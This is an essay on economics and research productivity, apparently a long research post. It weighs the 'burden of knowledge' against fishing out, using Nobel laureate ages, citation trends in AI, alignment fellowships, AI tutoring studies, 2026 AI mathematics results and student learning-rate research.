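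On the other hand, it leaves out narrower expertise, which is the part of the burden that slows growth in Jones's main model. Solo inventors switched fields about 6% less per decade between 1975 and 1993. If breadth had fallen at that rate for the entire century, it would have ended at 54% of its original level. The effect of this decline depends on β, the benefit of breadth. With β = 0.5, as in the earlier example, each researcher would contribute 27% less, and narrowing would explain another 26% of the fall. With β = 0.1, it would explain only 5%. Extending an 18-year trend to a whole century is also questionable, especially since more recent data on scientists show little narrowing.

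The burden of knowledge explains much less of the decline that Bloom and colleagues report. A fall to 30% over a century is about 1.2% a year, whereas they report a decline of about 5% a year for the whole economy. The later start lowers lifetime output by about 0.36% a year, which is 7% of their decline even if all of it shows up in output per researcher. Narrowing at 6% per decade, with β = 0.5, adds another 0.3% a year, or 6% of their decline. Together, the later start and narrowing account for about an eighth of the decline.

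Other causes could be as large or larger. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average researcher's ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, which would account for up to a third of the eightfold fall in research productivity between the 1960s and the 2000s. The true share may be smaller, because Bloom and colleagues count researchers by what they cost, and less able researchers are presumably paid less. Bloom and colleagues also mention that established companies may do more research merely to defend their market position, and that a decline in basic research may have left applied researchers with less to build on.

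All of these shares also depend on the assumption that later starts and narrower expertise reduce output. Fort and colleagues point out that Jones links age and team size to economic growth through his model and doesn't test the link in data on aggregate output.

### Telling the burden from fishing out

In Jones's model each researcher adds θ to the productivity level X every year, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it is θ/X. If we ignore crowding, it falls each year by

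(1 − χ) × g − β × (growth of b),

where g is the growth rate of the economy. Fishing out works through χ, the effect of existing technology, and the burden works through b, the breadth of researchers. (When breadth is shrinking, its growth is negative, so the second term adds to the fall.) Data on growth and the number of researchers reveal only the total.

If an economy grows by 1.5% a year while research productivity falls by 5% and breadth stays constant, χ must be about −2.3, which means severe fishing out. If χ is instead 0.5, as in the earlier example, the first term accounts for 0.75 percentage points of the fall, and narrowing has to account for the other 4.25. With β = 0.5, breadth would have to shrink by 8.5% a year. Both cases fit the data on growth and research effort equally well.

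Data on breadth can distinguish the burden of knowledge from fishing out. If breadth shrank by 8.5% a year, researchers' expertise would halve about every eight years, and nothing in the evidence on inventors or scientists comes close to that. If breadth instead fell by 6% a *decade*, β would have to be about 7 to produce the same decline, and a researcher with 10% less breadth would then contribute less than half as much. That is hard to believe, so the burden can't be the main reason for a decline as fast as the one Bloom and colleagues measure. But χ in this calculation covers every other cause along with fishing out, including weaker markets and less able researchers, so this doesn't show that fishing out is the main reason. Aghion and colleagues cite firm-level evidence from Klüppel and Knott (2023) against simple fishing out.

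A better test would follow researchers' output by age. If reaching the frontier takes longer, people produce less early in their careers, while fishing out reduces their output at every age. Jones's data on great achievements show the first pattern but couldn't show the second, because his method only estimates how productive people are at one age relative to another. If scientists of all ages had become half as productive, the ages of Nobel laureates would be the same. We would need a measure of each age group's absolute output that stays comparable over several decades, which is hard to get for the same reasons that ideas are hard to count.

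It would also help to compare researchers from different generations who have equally broad expertise and the same number of years since training. If the later researchers were less productive, the cause couldn't be narrower expertise or a later start, so it would have to be fishing out, crowding or lower ability. Comparing broad and narrow researchers of similar ability within one generation would give the estimate of β that Jones's model lacks.

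The clearest evidence would come from an event that made a field easier to learn without changing what remained to be discovered, such as the publication of a much better textbook. If the burden of knowledge is important, newcomers should start sooner or specialize less, and then produce more. If fishing out is the main obstacle, they would learn the field faster but find its remaining problems as hard as their predecessors did. The opening of Soviet mathematics wasn't such an event, because it gave mathematicians elsewhere not only more to learn but also new results to build on and new competitors.

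## Revolutions and young fields, where the frontier is nearer

The amount people must learn to reach the frontier can fall in two ways. New ideas can replace old ones, so that students no longer have to learn everything their teachers learned. Or people can start a new field, where there is little to learn yet. In both cases people could begin research sooner, or learn a broader area in the same number of years, even while total human knowledge keeps growing. Physics in the early 20th century is a well-documented example of replacement, and AI alignment looks like an example of a new field.

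### Young physicists and quantum mechanics

*Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) examines the ages at which 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine did their prize-winning work. Before 1905, laureates under 30 did about a fifth of this work, but by 2000 they did almost none, in line with the century-long rise in the age of great achievement. Physics laureates, however, became younger before they became older. The share who did their prize-winning work by 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, and the share who did it by 40 reached 78% in 1934 before falling to 19% by 2000. Chemistry and medicine had no such period.

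Physicists were building quantum mechanics in those years. In 1900 Max Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts, and a consistent theory followed between 1925 and 1927. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he developed matrix mechanics, the first full version of the theory, and Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac did their prize-winning work at 25 and 26. Heisenberg had nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism, but apparently he didn't need that knowledge to develop matrix mechanics.

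Jones and Weinberg compared the ages of physicists with three other trends. The first two were how many laureates had their doctorate by 25 and how much of the prize-winning work was theoretical. The third was the average age of the works cited by each year's 100 most-cited papers, relative to other sciences. If leading physicists cite mostly recent papers, they probably rely less on what earlier generations knew.

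| Measure in physics | Year of peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate by age 25 | 1911 | 1886–1936 |
| Prize-winning work by age 30 | 1923 | 1905–1942 |
| Theoretical share of prize-winning work | 1933 | 1925–1942 |
| Prize-winning work by age 40 | 1934 | 1924–1944 |
| Preference for citing recent papers | 1935 | 1930–1940 |

The two age peaks are 11 years apart, as we would expect if one generation had been unusually productive, since a physicist who was 29 in 1923 was 40 in 1934. But the intervals are so wide that this could be a coincidence.

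### Less to learn, more theory, or fresher minds?

The trends in the table fit the idea that physicists had less to learn. Jones and Weinberg also find the preference for recent papers when they follow individual physicists through their careers, and it peaks in 1920. So established physicists turned to recent papers too, and the change can't have come only from newcomers who had never read the older ones.

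Another possible explanation is the changing share of theoretical work, which depends less on accumulated facts and which people tend to do younger. Among laureates who got their doctorates at the same age, theorists did their prize-winning work about 4.4 years earlier than experimenters. But this can explain only a small part of the change. Even if the theoretical share had risen from zero to its peak of 46%, the average age would have fallen by only about two years (0.46 × 4.4). Jones and Weinberg also find that theorists and experimenters, considered separately, each got younger and then older.

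Weinberg also suggests that young scientists may have done better partly because they "never learned the older ways of thinking", as Grabmeier (2011) reports in *Breakthrough scientific discoveries no longer dominated by the very young*. On this view, old knowledge keeps people from seeing the alternative.

Several founders of quantum theory fit this view poorly. Planck was 42 in 1900, and Erwin Schrödinger was 38 when he published his wave version of the theory, which borrowed heavily from the classical mathematics of waves. Heisenberg's calculations used a strange kind of multiplication that he did not recognize. Max Born, his 42-year-old professor, recognized it as matrix multiplication, which he had learned as a student. So although some old physics became unnecessary, the new theory depended on some old mathematics.

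The ages of laureates can't show which explanation is right, because young people's share of the prizes rises whether the young get better or the old get worse. Jones and Weinberg say that they do not identify causes. Their estimate of the effect of training is also smaller than the burden of knowledge would suggest. Laureates who finished their doctorates one year later did their prize-winning work only about 0.3 years later, so a four-year rise in the age at doctorate would predict a delay of about 1.2 years. The average age at which laureates did that work rose by 7 to 13 years, depending on the field, from the period before 1905 to the period after 1985. But the age at doctorate is an imprecise measure of how much someone had to learn, which would pull the estimate down, and the interruptions of the Second World War pointed to a much larger effect. Having less to learn is still probably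 the best of these explanations, but the evidence for it is mostly a set of trends that rise and fall at roughly the same time.

### What a new theory makes unnecessary

If revolutions like this are common, the burden of knowledge might not grow at all. The online essay that contrasted Copernicus with Ptolemy makes this objection. It argues that astronomers once needed a lifetime to master Ptolemy's system and the measurements behind it, and that Copernicus removed that burden all at once. It counts the moves from alchemy to chemistry and from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's as similar cases, and claims there are thousands more.

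Ptolemy is an extreme example, however, because his system was wrong. Schools still teach Newton's mechanics, which is an excellent approximation at everyday speeds, and students who want to learn relativity do so afterwards. Einstein therefore added to what physicists must learn to reach the frontier. In the long run, so did the founders of quantum mechanics, since physics students now learn it after classical mechanics and electromagnetism. Physicists who did prize-winning work after 1985 were on average 50 when they did it, older than the laureates in chemistry and medicine.

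Another reply is that whoever invents a new theory has to know the old one, if only to explain why the new one is better. Copernicus had mastered Ptolemy's astronomy and kept epicycles in his own system. Heisenberg is only a partial exception. He was weak in classical physics, but he replaced an earlier, patched-together quantum theory of the atom, which he knew very well.

Suppose it takes eight years to reach the frontier of a field, including three spent learning a theory that someone then replaces with one that takes a year to learn. The inventor of the new theory needed all eight years, but later students need only six. If new discoveries add a fifth of a year of learning annually, the time needed will be back to eight years after a decade. A revolution can therefore help one generation a great deal without changing the trend, unless revolutions come often.

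The essay also argues that people can use knowledge without learning it. A software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without understanding how to make its chips, and a biologist can use an electron microscope that she couldn't build. This is true, and it must keep D far below the total stock of knowledge. It helps less when a person wants to study the inside of the tool, as AI safety researchers often do.

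### AI papers cite newer work, but more of it

Language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, had a revolution of its own. Someone who wanted to improve machine translation in 2005 had to learn about statistical tables of matching phrases, and neural networks made most of that unnecessary in the mid-2010s. The works that language-processing papers cite had been getting older since 1990, but from 2014 they got younger, according to earlier research that Nguyen and Eger (2024) discuss in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*

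Nguyen and Eger's data cover about 300,000 preprints from 2013 to 2022. In four subfields of AI, the average age of the cited works fell from about 12 years to less than 7, which closely resembles what happened in physics in the 1920s. Over the same period, the average age rose from 10.3 to 13.7 years in one branch of particle physics, and from 14.9 to 17.2 in the study of partial differential equations.

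But the average reference also gets younger when a field grows quickly, because most of the papers available to cite are new. The number of AI preprints in this sample grew from about 3,000 a year to nearly 38,000, or about 32% a year. In a literature that had always grown at that rate, the average paper would be between three and four years old. At 5.5%, Jones's figure for science as a whole, it would be nearly 19. References could therefore get much younger even if every old paper were as useful as before. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) adjusts for the growth in papers and finds that many fields still cite recent work disproportionately, so growth is probably not the whole explanation.

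Reference lists have meanwhile become longer. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) found that the average list in papers from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022, then shrank to 55 by 2024. The number of authors per paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. The burden of knowledge predicts both trends, but the lists could also be longer because references are far easier to find than in 1987, and the teams larger because large experiments need many people.

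A young literature can also be hard to learn because nobody has organized it. About 89% of the acronyms in NeurIPS titles and abstracts appear fewer than ten times, compared with 79% across science, so readers often have to learn a term just to read one paper. Standard readability scores for the abstracts have fallen too, although Rangarajan and Krishnan found no decline when they used AI models to judge the same abstracts. A good textbook would help newcomers reach the frontier sooner, even without any new discoveries.

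People have kept entering AI despite this. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Behind the Paper Explosion* that growth in the number of authors, not in papers per author, accounts for nearly all of the growth in AI papers since 2010. Most people who posted their first computer science preprint had already published elsewhere, so much of the influx consists of trained researchers. They had less to learn than beginners, and the time they took to get started in AI is only part of their training time, E.

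### How quickly newcomers publish in alignment

For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024, most of whom they found through the online forum LessWrong. The majority were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. If nobody had left, the 40% figure would mean that the field had grown 2.5-fold in two years. A field that grows that fast is full of young people however much there is to learn, so the survey doesn't show that people can reach the frontier of alignment very young.

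The time newcomers take to produce something is more informative. MATS, a fellowship in AI safety, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for 12 weeks. In 2025 it asked its alumni whether they had published anything since taking part. The table groups the answers of 106 people by cohort.

| MATS cohort | Respondents | Had published |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 20 | 85% |
| 6 | 23 | 74% |
| 7 | 30 | 73% |
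| 8 (most recent) | 33 | 36% |

About a third of respondents had published soon after the programme, compared with about three quarters of those who had more time. These rates are probably too high, because successful alumni are more likely to answer, and MATS treats the survey as an upper bound.

Anthropic, the AI company, runs a four-month fellowship open to people "regardless of previous experience", and reports that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, that figure comes from the first cohort, a six-month program with places for 10 to 15 people, so it is based on roughly a dozen papers.

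Still, months are very short compared with the roughly 11 years between age 18 and a typical first patent. Part of the difference is that the months usually follow a degree. Anthropic asks for a strong technical background and fluent programming in Python. Among MATS alumni, 40% had a bachelor's degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. Someone who graduates at 22 and publishes at 23 has studied for about five years since leaving school, which is still less than half of the 11 years before a typical first patent.

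The fellowships are also very selective, with about 120 offers for 2,200 applicants to MATS in 2026. A mentor who already knows the field proposes or approves each fellow's question, steers the fellow away from what others have tried, and usually knows what a publishable result would look like. In Jones's model, the fellow supplies a narrow piece of a team's knowledge. Larger teams may have let inventors get their names on patents younger in the same way. To measure the distance to the frontier properly, we would want to know when former fellows first come up with a good research question of their own, but nobody seems to have collected that data.

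In Jones's model, people in a field with half the distance to the frontier train for as long as everyone else and become twice as broad, so the model gives no reason to expect researchers in alignment to be young. But this prediction applies only after people have had time to move between fields until lifetime incomes are equal, and alignment has hardly had time for that.

### Conceptual work and deep engineering

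The distance to the frontier may also differ a lot between kinds of alignment research. Conceptual researchers use argument and mathematics to work out what it would mean for an AI system to have the right aims, or how a training method could go wrong. Experimental researchers train, test or take apart actual models. Since theorists among the Nobel laureates did their best work earlier than experimenters, we might expect newcomers to contribute sooner to conceptual work than to experimental work.

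Yet the quick papers in Anthropic's programme come from experiments. Fellows mostly use models that anyone can download or reach over the internet, so they can test how a model behaves without knowing how to build one. The laptop argument works here. It would not work for changing how a company trains its largest models, which takes deep engineering skill and knowledge that companies partly keep to themselves. The fellowship figures don't measure how long that takes to learn.

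Even within experimental work, the skills differ. MATS (2026) analyzed its admissions and found that mentors in interpretability, which studies the internal workings of models, put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills when choosing fellows. Mentors who work on supervising and containing AI systems put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in, but among those who got in, they had almost no relation to how mentors later rated their work. Coding may still matter, because mentors only rated people who had been good enough to be chosen. Height is a poor guide to who is best among professional basketball players for the same reason.

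In conceptual work, it's hard to tell when somebody has reached the frontier. Heisenberg's theory had to agree with the measured light from atoms. A newcomer can write an argument about how a future AI system would behave in the first week, and there may be no measurements to test it against yet. Early output is therefore weaker evidence that the frontier is near when the work is conceptual than when it is experimental.

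### A young field, or one that nobody has mapped

A field can look shallow because it is young and has few results to learn, or because nobody knows which knowledge it needs. Fermat's Last Theorem looked shallow for the second reason. A schoolchild can understand the problem, and for more than three centuries amateurs could start work on it after very little study. In the 1980s mathematicians connected it to the theory of elliptic curves, and it turned out that a solver would need some of the most advanced mathematics of the 20th century. Andrew Wiles, already an expert on elliptic curves, needed about seven more years to prove it. A solution had always required a lot of knowledge, but before the 1980s nobody could have said what to study.

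In a field that is merely young, results should build on one another, so later newcomers would need to learn more and the field should make progress on its main problem. In an unmapped field, people may keep publishing quickly without making such progress. Fast publication is consistent with both. It could also occur because easy discoveries haven't yet been fished out, so it isn't enough to show that the burden of knowledge is light.

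Most of the alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing approaches covered the plausible ones well. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about testing what models can do. Berg and colleagues suspect that this is because progress in those areas is easier to measure, but they favour neglected approaches and so have a stake in that explanation. More than 55% of respondents thought that the field should draw on more disciplines, and they disagreed about whether alignment work requires an engineering background.

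These are opinions from one 2024 survey, and people can misjudge their own field in either direction. But if the respondents are right, the few months a fellow needs are only enough to reach a publishable paper on an existing line of research, and reaching a solution could take much longer. If a solution depends on ideas from neuroscience or economics, for example, someone would have to learn enough of those fields too, and both b and D in E = bD would be larger than the fellowships suggest.

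## Do AI tools shorten the path to the frontier?

AI can change how long people take to reach the research frontier in three ways. It can help them learn faster. It can supply knowledge they would otherwise have to learn. It can also make discoveries, which move the frontier and may leave newcomers with more to learn.

These effects multiply. Suppose a field takes ten years to learn. If students learn 25% faster with AI, they need eight years. If AI also lets them skip a fifth of the material, they need 6.4. But if the distance to the frontier then grows by half, they need 9.6 years, almost as long as before.

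### Learning with a chatbot

An hour with an AI tutor can teach as much as an hour with a human one. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people two practice tests for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. Between the tests, some spent an hour with an AI tutor, some with an expert human tutor on a video call, and some watching unrelated videos. People with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutoring had nearly the same effect. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session, while a human tutor typically costs $75 an hour.

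No group spent the hour studying alone, so the experiment can't show that people learn faster with AI than from a good textbook. The second test also came straight after the tutoring.

A chatbot can also do the student's work for her. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) taught Python to 107 students, most of whom had never used it. The students had 45 minutes to work through up to 24 short lessons with exercises, and some could ask ChatGPT (an early version, GPT-3.5) for help. Nobody could use it during the final test. A second experiment, with 69 students, differed only in letting students copy and paste. Access to the chatbot didn't significantly change test scores in either experiment.

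Among the students with the chatbot, those who could copy and paste asked for many more ready-made solutions. They got through 1.7 more exercises, but answered 1.4 fewer test questions correctly than students who had completed the same number of exercises without copying and pasting. Each extra exercise added about two thirds of a correct answer on the test, so going faster gained them about 1.2 correct answers, which didn't quite make up for the 1.4 they lost by understanding less.

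Students who asked for more explanations scored higher on the test, by about a quarter of a question per request. But Lehmann and colleagues didn't assign anyone to ask for explanations, so curiosity may have led some students both to ask more and to learn more.

Shallow understanding is probably worse for a future researcher than these totals suggest, because later material builds on earlier material. Lehmann and colleagues also compared the homework of 113 students in two graduate programming courses with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Students whose code closely matched ChatGPT's did worse on later questions. This held when the comparison relied on ChatGPT outages, which had little to do with students' ability. By that estimate, each copied solution lowered a student's score on every later question by 6% of full marks. The figure can't hold for a whole course, since 17 copied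 solutions would then lower later scores by more than full marks, but the direction of the effect agrees with the experiments.

In the experiments, the chatbot reduced understanding among students who knew less at the start, but tended to help better-prepared students. Students with the chatbot also overestimated how much they had learned. So AI may help people more once they know some of a field than at the beginning, when they can't easily tell whether they have understood something.

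Results were similar in a course on mathematical proof, which is closer to research. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found that students with early access to an AI tutor did better on homework but not on exams.

We also don't know how long the benefits last. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three ways of studying with AI. People learned a lot with all three, but a follow-up four weeks later was inconclusive about whether the most effective one had kept its advantage. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI tutors can improve learning, but that there is much less evidence on whether students still remember the material later or can apply it to new problems. Researchers need to do both for years, so we can't convert any of these results into years of training saved. Newer models explain things much better than GPT-3.5 did,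 but they also give students better solutions to copy.

### Learning by doing the work

Much of a researcher's training consists of doing research tasks and gradually getting better at them. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) accept that AI could make accumulated knowledge easier to navigate, and cite Jones on why that matters. But they point out that AI takes over the tasks through which doctoral students learn to do research, such as writing, debugging and working out what a statistical result means.

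Whether handing routine work to AI lengthens training depends on whether AI can pass on the skills that students now get from practice. The physicist Xiao-Liang Qi, in *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), argues that it can. Papers leave out how to choose a promising direction or judge whether an unexpected result is an error, so every new student spends a long time rebuilding this know-how. Qi thinks AI models make it possible to copy and share it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues instead that the texts models learn from lack this expertise, because people acquire it by doing. In that case, students would still need the practice, and laboratories that hand the routine work to AI would have to provide it deliberately. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, notes that organizations in aviation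 and nuclear control keep some steps manual so that their staff don't lose skills they may need.

People also have to want to train. The mathematician Henry Bradford, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), worries that bright young people may no longer have enough incentive to spend the years that mathematics requires. If he is right, fewer people will reach the frontier even if AI shortens the path.

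### Knowledge that people don't need to learn

In Jones's model, every researcher pays for her own education, and her knowledge is lost when she retires. An AI company pays to train a model once and can then run thousands of copies. Discussing the ever longer training of experts, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) points out that what an AI system has learned is never "reset", so nobody has to repeat the training for each new one. Companies must still pay to retrain their models as knowledge advances, as Jeannot (2026) notes in *The Industrialization of Research*, but this cost no longer rises with the number of researchers. A single model also covers far more of the circle of knowledge than any person, so its breadth, b, is very large.

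A researcher who needs a statistical method from another field for one calculation can ask a model to apply it, but she still has to learn the method if she wants to improve it. If AI had already let many researchers work outside their specialties, we might expect a visible change in specialization after chatbots came into wide use, but Nee and colleagues found no clear break after 2022.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

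Mathematics is where AI has done the most without human experts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 problems, and in November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

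Some of the results fit the idea that the burden of knowledge had held human mathematicians back, and that a system which had read everything was free of it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Jeannot, it used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, writes that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both used a technique he had used in his own work. A specialist in either problem would have had little reason to learn the technique.

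But these systems also reason well and search through many possibilities, and in other cases that seems to matter more than how much they know. Jeannot recounts that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked for several weeks on a combinatorics problem that Anthropic's Claude then solved in a few hours, after about thirty attempts. Knuth already had the background knowledge. Another example is the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps. A computer can check a candidate network exactly, so a program can try huge numbers of them. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 by early October, covering 80 of the 126 cases in the standard table. He can't show that AI caused the increase, but people or machines can make progress on this problem without mastering much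 of the literature.

Wide knowledge is not enough by itself. A few years ago, language models had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read, yet people mocked them because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. The changes since then have probably been mostly in their reasoning and in how much computing they can use on a problem.

A mathematical result can take surprisingly little computing. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and reported results on 9% of them. If the failed attempts took just as long, each success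 took about 32 hours of computing including the failures, still less than a working week.

So we can't infer from the results how large the burden was for humans. We also can't separate the burden from fishing out, because a problem may be too hard for any human, however well trained, but solvable by a system that reasons better. A cleaner test would be to train two models with the same reasoning ability and computing budget, one on all of mathematics and the other on a single field, and give both the same problems. If the narrow model failed mainly on problems whose solutions draw on other fields, the difference in performance would give an estimate of β, the benefit of breadth, at least for machines.

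### More to understand

OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 manuscripts. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The proof relies on a completely new construction that she found bizarre.

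Estimates of how long such proofs take to understand are only rough impressions. In Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton says he cares about at least 13 of the solved problems, and he expects checking and digesting their proofs to take months. If that means six months, each proof takes about two weeks, and one person would need about 14 years for all 372. Moshkovitz got a clear statement of one part of a proof by asking an AI model, which combined claims from all over the paper. Both mathematicians were reacting within days of the release, and the work may go faster than they expected.

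A newcomer doesn't need to learn all these proofs, so the distance to the frontier hasn't grown in proportion to their number, and it may have shrunk in places. About 21% of the October results are counterexamples. When a conjecture turns out to be false, students can skip much of the work people did trying to prove it. A proof can also reduce what students need to study, because they can use the theorem without learning the partial results that led up to it. But a student who wants to extend the new methods has to understand them, and some seem to be long and unfamiliar. Aaronson expects practical uses to come once mathematicians understand the ideas, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well.

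*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that if discovery keeps accelerating, it may become infeasible for any scientist to engage deeply with enough of their own field. Researchers could then cover less ground, or accept more results without understanding them.

### More to check

Results can also pile up because somebody has to check them. DeBardeleben argues that AI now produces so many candidate results in mathematics that reviewing, correcting and absorbing them has become the bottleneck. Something similar may happen in other fields. Castellacci and colleagues describe Grafström's 2025 model of academic work, in which AI takes over some tasks but creates others, such as verification, so researchers probably end up working more.

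Checking AI output takes expertise, so relying on AI and checking its work does little to reduce how much a newcomer must learn. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a novice may need days to assess a claim that an expert can assess in minutes. A newcomer can therefore use AI to produce something that looks like frontier research long before she can tell whether it is right.

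In mathematics, computers can do much of the checking. About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. But a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that nobody had done this for the new results. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, about 5% of the total, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Confirming a statement takes much less knowledge than following the proof, so a mathematician could rely on verified results from fields she has never studied in depth.

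DeBardeleben raises the objection that capable AI should make checking easier too, since checking is also reasoning. He answers that reasoning can't replace a measurement nobody has made. A chemist with a thousand plausible AI-generated hypotheses still has to wait for laboratory time, and she needs to know enough chemistry to decide which to test first and whether the instruments are working.

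## Do more intelligent people learn faster?

People can reach the research frontier sooner if they are taught better or learn faster. A person's learning speed, a, is how much they learn per year of training relative to a typical researcher, who has a = 1. Someone with a = 2 would learn in four years what takes a typical researcher eight. More intelligent researchers would need less training to reach the same expertise only if a rises with general intelligence. General intelligence is the common factor behind performance on varied mental tests, and IQ tests estimate it.

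The largest datasets on how students practise seem to show that nearly everyone learns at the same rate, though most teachers would probably say that more intelligent people obviously learn faster.

### Four differences that look alike

Suppose Ben masters a topic in an hour by doing twelve five-minute exercises, and Ana masters it in half an hour. She might have known half of it already and needed only six exercises. She might have started with the same knowledge as Ben but learned twice as much from each exercise. Or she might have needed all twelve but finished each one in two and a half minutes. We couldn't tell which from their total times alone.

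Only the gain per exercise and the time per exercise belong in a. Their effects multiply, so someone who gained twice as much from each exercise and finished it in half the time would have a = 4. A head start saves time only once, so it matters less the more someone has to learn. If Ana already knows half of the first topic in a course of 50 equally long topics, she saves 1% of the work.

People may also differ in the hardest material they can master. Ben could be as quick as Ana at algebra and still never understand the advanced mathematics she later learns. If the frontier lies beyond his limit, he won't reach it even with extra years of training.

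### About seven attempts per skill

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues analysed 1.3 million answers that nearly 7,000 students gave in educational software. The 27 datasets covered mathematics, science and languages, from late elementary school to college. The researchers had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what set them apart.

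They divided each course into narrow skills. Knowing that the multiplication comes first in 30 − 2 × 8 is one example. For each student and skill, they assumed that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts,

where p is the chance of getting the next exercise right on the first try. The left side is the log odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.4 when p is 80%. Accuracy rises more slowly as it approaches 100%, and using log odds turns that curve into a straight line. The starting level and the learning rate each combine an overall average with one adjustment for the student and one for the skill.

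The typical student began at about 65% accuracy after a lecture or some reading. Her accuracy then rose by about 2.5 percentage points per attempt and reached 80% after about seven attempts. Koedinger and colleagues count 80% as mastery. The table compares students a quarter of the way up each ranking with students three quarters of the way up.

| | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
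| Accuracy at the start | 55% | 75% |
| Attempts to reach 80%, ranked by starting level | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Gain per attempt, in percentage points | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Attempts to reach 80%, ranked by learning rate | 7.9 | 6.9 |

Slower learners needed only one more attempt than faster learners, but students who started at a low level needed nine more than students who started at a high level.

How similar the learning rates are depends on how they are compared. The faster learner is about 14% faster measured by the number of attempts needed, and 50% faster measured by gains in percentage points. The learning rates themselves span 0.018 log odds around a typical value of 0.09, a difference of about 22%. These figures disagree partly because each is a median over 27 different datasets. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, puts the difference in log odds at a factor of two, but that is hard to reconcile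 with a gap of only one attempt between faster and slower learners. All of these differences are small compared with the differences in starting level, but even 22% could matter to someone who has to train for ten years.

Other groups have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, applied the same model to about 820,000 answers from more than 15,000 American school students on six geometry topics. They work for the company that makes the software. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate ranged from about 4% to 26% of the average rate across topics.

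Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, studied 7,161 users of an app that writes exercises with AI. Slower learners needed 8.3 attempts and faster learners 7.0, while students who started low needed 12.2 and those who started high needed 2.8. This is weaker evidence because the app creates a new set of skills from each student's course material, so most skills were practiced by only one student. A fast learner with hard material could therefore look the same as a slow learner with easy material.

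### Learning from the lesson

Skycak, who has taught mathematics to accelerated classes, has a more serious objection. The students had usually been given a lesson before they started to practise, so their "starting level" includes whatever they learned from it. In his example, taken from the paper's figures, one student gets 75% right after the lesson and needs three or four exercises to reach 80%, while another gets 55% right and needs 13. By the paper's definition they learn at almost the same rate, 0.08 and 0.09 log odds per attempt. But if neither knew anything about the topic before the lesson, the first student learned far more from it.

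Koedinger and colleagues attribute the different starting levels to earlier experience, such as a child talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. Such experience surely explains part of the gap, but their data can't show how much, because the software recorded nothing until practice began. A test before the lesson would separate what students already knew from what the lesson taught them.

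This matters more for researchers than for schoolchildren because much of a researcher's training consists of reading papers and listening to talks, without any exercises. If intelligent people's advantage is mainly that they take in more from an explanation, a study of practice attempts would miss most of that advantage and record the rest as prior knowledge.

### Which attempts to count

The estimates also depend on how much of each student's practice is included. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, obtained 26 of the 27 original datasets and closely reproduced the original results. They then fitted the same model to selected parts of the data.

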